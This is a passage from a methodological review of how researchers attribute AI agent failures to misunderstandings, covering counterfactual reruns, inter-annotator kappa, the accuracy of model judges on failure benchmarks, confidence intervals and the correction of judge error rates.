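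Another way to establish the cause of a failure is to insert an error into a successful run. *ReCast* describes a benchmark made this way, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its builders inserted one controlled error into each successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The label is therefore correct if the rest of the run would have gone well without the error. If the agent sometimes fails after that point anyway, the benchmark will include some runs in which the inserted error was harmless.

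These runs can test whether a judge finds a known error, but they can't show what share of agents' natural errors are misunderstandings, because the benchmark's builders chose the mix of its 18 kinds of error. Inserted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the benchmark's eight text-based systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, so a judge could find the error by looking for the gap.

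Some methods are described as interventions but don't rerun the task. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model correct the suspect steps in a trace and then simulate the outcome. This improved agreement with the Who&When labels, but the simulated outcome is a model's guess and cannot replace a rerun.

### Whether the restored run matches the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something earlier in its run should restore the state at that point, change only the thing they blame, and let the same agent continue. They also call for measuring whether the restored run behaves like the original when nothing has changed. They name several methods that run interventions, including DoVer and Who&When Pro, but found none that reports this measurement.

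Their reason is that a saved copy can look perfect and still be incomplete. They tested 24 points in simulated tasks where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the agent so that no language model could add variation. At each point they saved the state, restored it, and compared what happened next with the live run. The restored copies matched the saved state byte for byte, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

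The program used a stream of random numbers to decide which tool calls would fail. The live run was partway through the stream, but the saved copy did not record its position, so the restored run read different numbers and different tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 cases matched at both failure rates.

Five copies restored from the same point always matched one another, even when all five differed from the live run, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the difference.

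How much this matters in practice is unclear. The script retried failed calls, and the final grade was the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change the results of a real agent, which might give up after a failed call or try something else. They also have not yet applied their proposed standard themselves.

An exact match may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of the four repeated calls produced the same text. In that case, the tester has to run both the edited and unedited versions many times and compare success rates, as in the shop example.

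Shen and colleagues show how much work a careful version of this test takes. Before resuming any run, they executed its recorded commands again and compared every output and changed file with the record. They could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs this way and discarded the rest, which makes the remaining sample less representative of tasks with unpredictable output. They then needed 15,576 resumed runs to study 47 failed runs.

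The wording test avoids most of this because it starts from the beginning and needs only a fresh copy of the environment. A restored state is necessary when the suspected misunderstanding arose partway through. For example, the shop's agent may have lost the exemption for recent buyers when its software shortened a long conversation. The developer could restore the state just after the shortening, then resume ten times with the exemption put back into the conversation and ten times without it. The restored state must come from before the agent deleted anyone. Otherwise the database would already be damaged, and the agent could fail with correct instructions even if the lost exemption was the whole cause of the original failure.

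## Checking the labels and computing the share

Rerunning failures is expensive, so most counts of misunderstandings will still rely on labels that someone assigned by reading traces. The usual check is to have a second person label the same failures without seeing the first person's labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which two annotators give the same label. It overstates how well they are doing, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

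kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.8 as strong agreement.

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 failures and decide whether the agent misread the goal in each.

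| | Second annotator: misread goal | Second annotator: something else |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: misread goal | 45 | 5 |
| First annotator: something else | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. Each uses "misread goal" half the time, so random labels would match in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of cases. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Misread goals are probably much rarer than that. They were about a tenth of the decisive errors in AgentRx, and a sample with a similar share might look like this.

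| | Second annotator: misread goal | Second annotator: something else |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: misread goal | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: something else | 5 | 85 |

The annotators still agree on 90 failures. But each now labels 90% of the failures "something else", so chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

This is why Tang and colleagues report raw agreement for their developer sessions, arguing that kappa can be misleadingly low when one category dominates. The same ten disagreements do cut kappa almost in half here, but the lower figure is also informative. Both annotators would report a narrow share of 10%, even though they agreed on only five of the 15 failures that at least one of them called misread goals.

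### Do people agree more on what went wrong than on why?

The best evidence that labellers agree less about causes than about symptoms comes from Tang and colleagues, because the same two researchers labelled the same 100 episodes for both. They agreed on 79% of the symptoms and 65% of the causes. The model judge matched their final labels for 84% of symptoms and 72% of causes.

The 65% is the agreement between people's first attempts, whereas the 72% is the agreement between the judge and labels that the researchers had settled by discussion. The higher figure therefore does not necessarily mean that the judge labelled better than the people. When two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the same episodes, they agreed on the cause 60% of the time.

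If both researchers used each cause label about as often as the judge did across the whole dataset, they would have agreed by chance on a little under a quarter of the episodes, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.55 for the causes. There was less reason to avoid kappa here than in the example with rare misread goals, because no single cause dominates the data.

Other results don't fit the rule so well. The same two researchers agreed on only 71% of episodes when they judged how severe the damage was, and the model judge was right 64% of the time, lower than its score for causes. Damage severity is a question about what happened, but judging it requires separating wasted effort from real damage, and people do that differently.

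MAST's labels also mostly describe symptoms. In the first round, three experts labelled five traces and reached a kappa of only 0.24. Cemri and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definitions, splitting some failure modes and merging others. The kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The paper's reported kappa of 0.88 is the average of those last two rounds, so it covers ten of the 15 traces the experts labelled.

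*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had four experts judge whether cooperating agents had "grounded" what they told each other, for example by confirming a count before relying on it. This is also a question about what happened, and the experts' agreement was only 0.398 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

AgentRx's annotators agreed strongly even though its labels are about causes. Barke and colleagues had three annotators label 30 runs independently. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, averaging 0.89. The annotators shared a set of guidelines and gave each run a single category. Some of the runs came from Flash, where a run usually has only one error to choose from.

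Even when the members of a team agree closely on labels, outsiders may choose different ones. The AgentRx and Who&When teams, for example, often disagreed about the same runs.

The gap between symptoms and causes in the developer sessions is probably real, but across studies the definitions seem to matter at least as much. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, compared a model-based checker with human annotators on 2,586 requirements for a personal-assistant agent. The checker and the annotators disagreed on 65 requirements, and 62 of those disagreements were about how to read the requirement, not about the evidence. In 34 cases, the checker failed the agent over the literal wording or a single clause, while the annotators thought the agent had met the requirement overall.

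Better definitions can settle disagreements of that kind, but they can't help when the record doesn't contain the cause, as in more than a quarter of the developers' episodes. Both problems will affect the share of failures attributed to misunderstanding, because calculating it requires labeling why each failure happened.

### How well model judges find the cause

Cemri and colleagues compared the labels from their judge, OpenAI's o1, with the experts' labels on ten traces. With examples of each failure mode in its prompt, the judge reached a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failure modes the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failure modes it reported was not in the experts' labels. Without the examples, its kappa was 0.58, although 89% of its yes-or-no decisions were still right. Accuracy can be high despite the lower kappa because most of the 14 failure modes are absent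 from any given trace, and each one the judge correctly marks absent counts as a right decision.

AgentRx's judges had a harder task because they had to identify the category of the one failure that decided the run. GPT-5, as the judge, was right in about 30% to 66% of runs, depending on the setting and the evidence it received. It scored lowest on τ-bench's retail conversations and highest on Flash's short troubleshooting runs. Even its best score was far below the agreement between human annotators.

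Long traces are even harder to label. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 traces, 117 from research tasks and 31 from software tasks, in which four experts marked the location and category of 841 errors. The software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, and three of the eight models tested could not process them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the category right for 18% of the errors in research traces and 5% in software traces, or 11% overall.

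Newer models have improved on this, but mostly when they read the trace in pieces.

| Judge | Research traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace (May 2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, one step at a time (May 2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, TRAIL's own judge (October 2026) | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, checking each claim against the trace (October 2026) | 44% | 10% |

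The May results come from Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, and the October results from Sanayei and colleagues. The two teams describe the score differently, so the table doesn't show that the older model is the better judge. Madvil and colleagues describe it as the share of the judge's reported errors that match an annotation, and Sanayei and colleagues as the share of annotated errors that the judge finds. A judge that reports only a few obvious errors could score very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

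Some of the judges' apparent errors may be faults in TRAIL's labels. Madvil and colleagues found that "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", the two categories needed to measure misunderstandings, have nearly the same definition. In one trace, the annotators applied both to a single step in which the agent answered from its own knowledge when it should have used a search tool.

Deshpande and colleagues report that reviewers changed the annotations on about 5% of the steps they checked (62 of 1,141), and treat this as high agreement. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, and agreement is easier to reach that way than when people label from scratch. The 5% is also a share of all steps, most of which contain no error. If the reviewed traces were typical, about 330 of the steps contained an error, and the 62 changes equal nearly a fifth of that number.

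A common category can also make a judge look better than it is. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with a baseline that used only the frequency of each TRAIL category. The judge scored 0.497 and the baseline 0.459 when all the labels were pooled, but the baseline fell to 0.199 when every category was weighted equally, while the judge scored 0.459. The equally weighted score is the better guide for a rare category such as misread goals.

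Smaller studies also found that judges are weakest on fine distinctions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models reading whole debates between agents could sometimes identify broad categories of failure but did especially badly on detailed ones. In *MAESTRO* (2026), an agent replied that its tools could not answer a question. One model judge classified the reply as an empty prediction and another as a wrong fact.

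### What to do with undetermined cases

Suppose that, once the labels are final, annotators have sorted 200 failures into 50 misread goals, 30 broken constraints, 90 execution errors and 30 undetermined cases, with no specification gaps. The broad share counts misread goals and broken constraints, 80 failures in total, but its value depends on how the 30 undetermined cases are treated.

| Treatment of the 30 undetermined cases | Calculation | Broad share |
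|---|---|---|
| Count them as execution errors | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 80 / 170 | 47% |
| Count them as misunderstandings | 110 / 200 | 55% |

If the other labels are right, the true share must lie between 40% and 55%. The 47% figure is a guess that assumes the undetermined failures have the same mix of causes as the rest. That assumption looks wrong for the developer sessions, where the undetermined episodes were mostly execution failures.

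The gap between the two limits always equals the undetermined share of all failures, which is 15 percentage points here. In the developer sessions it would be about 27 points, wide enough to hide most of the differences between published studies.

### The range around a share

Even perfect labels describe only the failures in the sample. Another set of failures from the same agent and the same kind of task would give a somewhat different share. The Wilson interval estimates how far off the sample is likely to be:

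limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of failures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

In ElderBench, 36 of AutoGLM's 63 failures were in the class that includes misread requests, so p is 0.571. The term before the ± sign is 0.602, the term after it is 0.126, and the divisor is 1.061. The limits are therefore 0.476 / 1.061 and 0.728 / 1.061, or about 45% and 69%.

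The textbook alternative, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for rare categories. Flash had no misread goals among its 42 failures, so the textbook formula gives a range from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that such errors never happen. The Wilson interval runs from zero to about 8%.

In the invented sample of 200, the two kinds of uncertainty add up. The interval around 40% runs from about 33% to 47%, and the interval around 55% runs from about 48% to 62%, so a careful report would give a range from about 33% to 62%.

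Investigating a few of the undetermined cases would narrow that range. Suppose the annotators pick ten of the 30 at random, run the tests from the previous section on them, and find that two were misunderstandings. The Wilson interval for two out of ten is wide, about 6% to 51%, but it applies only to the 30 undetermined failures. Between 2 and 15 of those would be misunderstandings, which puts the broad share of the sample between 41% and 48% instead of between 40% and 55%.

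The formula assumes the failures are independent, but in benchmark studies they often aren't. The 1,184 failed coding runs came from seven models in three scaffolds working on the same tasks, so one badly worded task could produce twenty or more similar failures. A Wilson interval that counted these as independent would be too narrow.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has many pairs of review comments on each of 82 scientific papers, so it recalculates its result on 10,000 random samples of whole papers, drawn with replacement. The middle 95% of those results form the confidence interval. A study of agents could resample whole tasks in the same way.

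### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Neither the Wilson interval nor a larger sample corrects for a judge that makes systematic errors. That takes two more numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of real misunderstandings that the judge labels as misunderstandings, and *specificity* is the share of other failures that it correctly labels as something else. The observed share combines the real misunderstandings the judge catches with the other failures it mislabels:

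observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two rates from cases people have labelled and reporting an interval with the result.

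Suppose a judge labels 20% of failures as misunderstandings, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected share is (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or about 8%. Among 1,000 failures with 77 real misunderstandings, the judge would catch about 62. It would also mislabel 15% of the other 923, or about 138, so more than two thirds of its 200 labels would be wrong. The share of wrong labels is higher for rarer categories, because there are more other failures to mislabel.

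Sometimes a classifier's errors nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automated classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for agents, and it flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 add-ons that people had labelled, the classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. Correcting for these error rates raises the share only to 26.5%, because the classifier missed about as many flawed add-ons as it flagged sound ones.

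The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses. In the example with the 20% share, a specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.85 would give 14%, and a specificity of 0.80 would give zero. If the 0.85 came from 100 labelled failures, its Wilson interval would run from about 0.77 to 0.91, so all three values would be consistent with the data. With a specificity below 0.80, the formula gives a negative share. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the observed share is smaller than the false positive rate.

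*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, meaning the judge does little better than guessing.

A judge can also miss most misunderstandings. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring agents that handled customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had found. On one set of conversations it reported none at all, but a reported rate of zero from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate. The AgentRx judge was similarly weak at detecting misread goals in retail runs when it lacked the log of rule violations.

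A single accuracy figure, such as the 72% for causes in the developer sessions, isn't enough for the correction. If a tenth of the failures in a sample are misread goals, a judge that never uses that label can still be 90% accurate. The two rates should be measured for the share being reported. If a judge often confuses misread goals with broken constraints, its narrow share will be badly off, but its broad share may be fine because it includes both categories.

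The judge's error rates must also be measured on the same kind of runs as the ones being studied, because the correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate across settings. The AgentRx scores vary widely between settings, which suggests that this assumption is often false. The calibration labels come from people, so the correction matches the judge's results to the annotators' judgments, including any mistakes they share.

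### What a published share should state

- The agent, the model and scaffold behind it, the dates of the runs, and who wrote the tasks.
- How many runs failed, how many the researchers removed because of infrastructure faults, and whether the share counts runs, errors or complaints.
- The definition of each category, and the number of failures in each, so that readers can calculate the narrow, broad and widest shares themselves.
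- The rule for choosing the decisive error when a run contains several.
- Agreement between annotators on the cause, as both raw agreement and kappa, with the number of failures they labelled independently and whether they had helped write the categories.
- For a model judge, its sensitivity and specificity for the reported share, measured on human-labelled runs of the same kind, and the share before and after correction.
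- The number of undetermined cases, and the share with all of them counted as misunderstandings and with none.
- An interval that allows for repeated runs of the same task.
- How many of the labels the researchers tested by rerunning the task, and how many passed.
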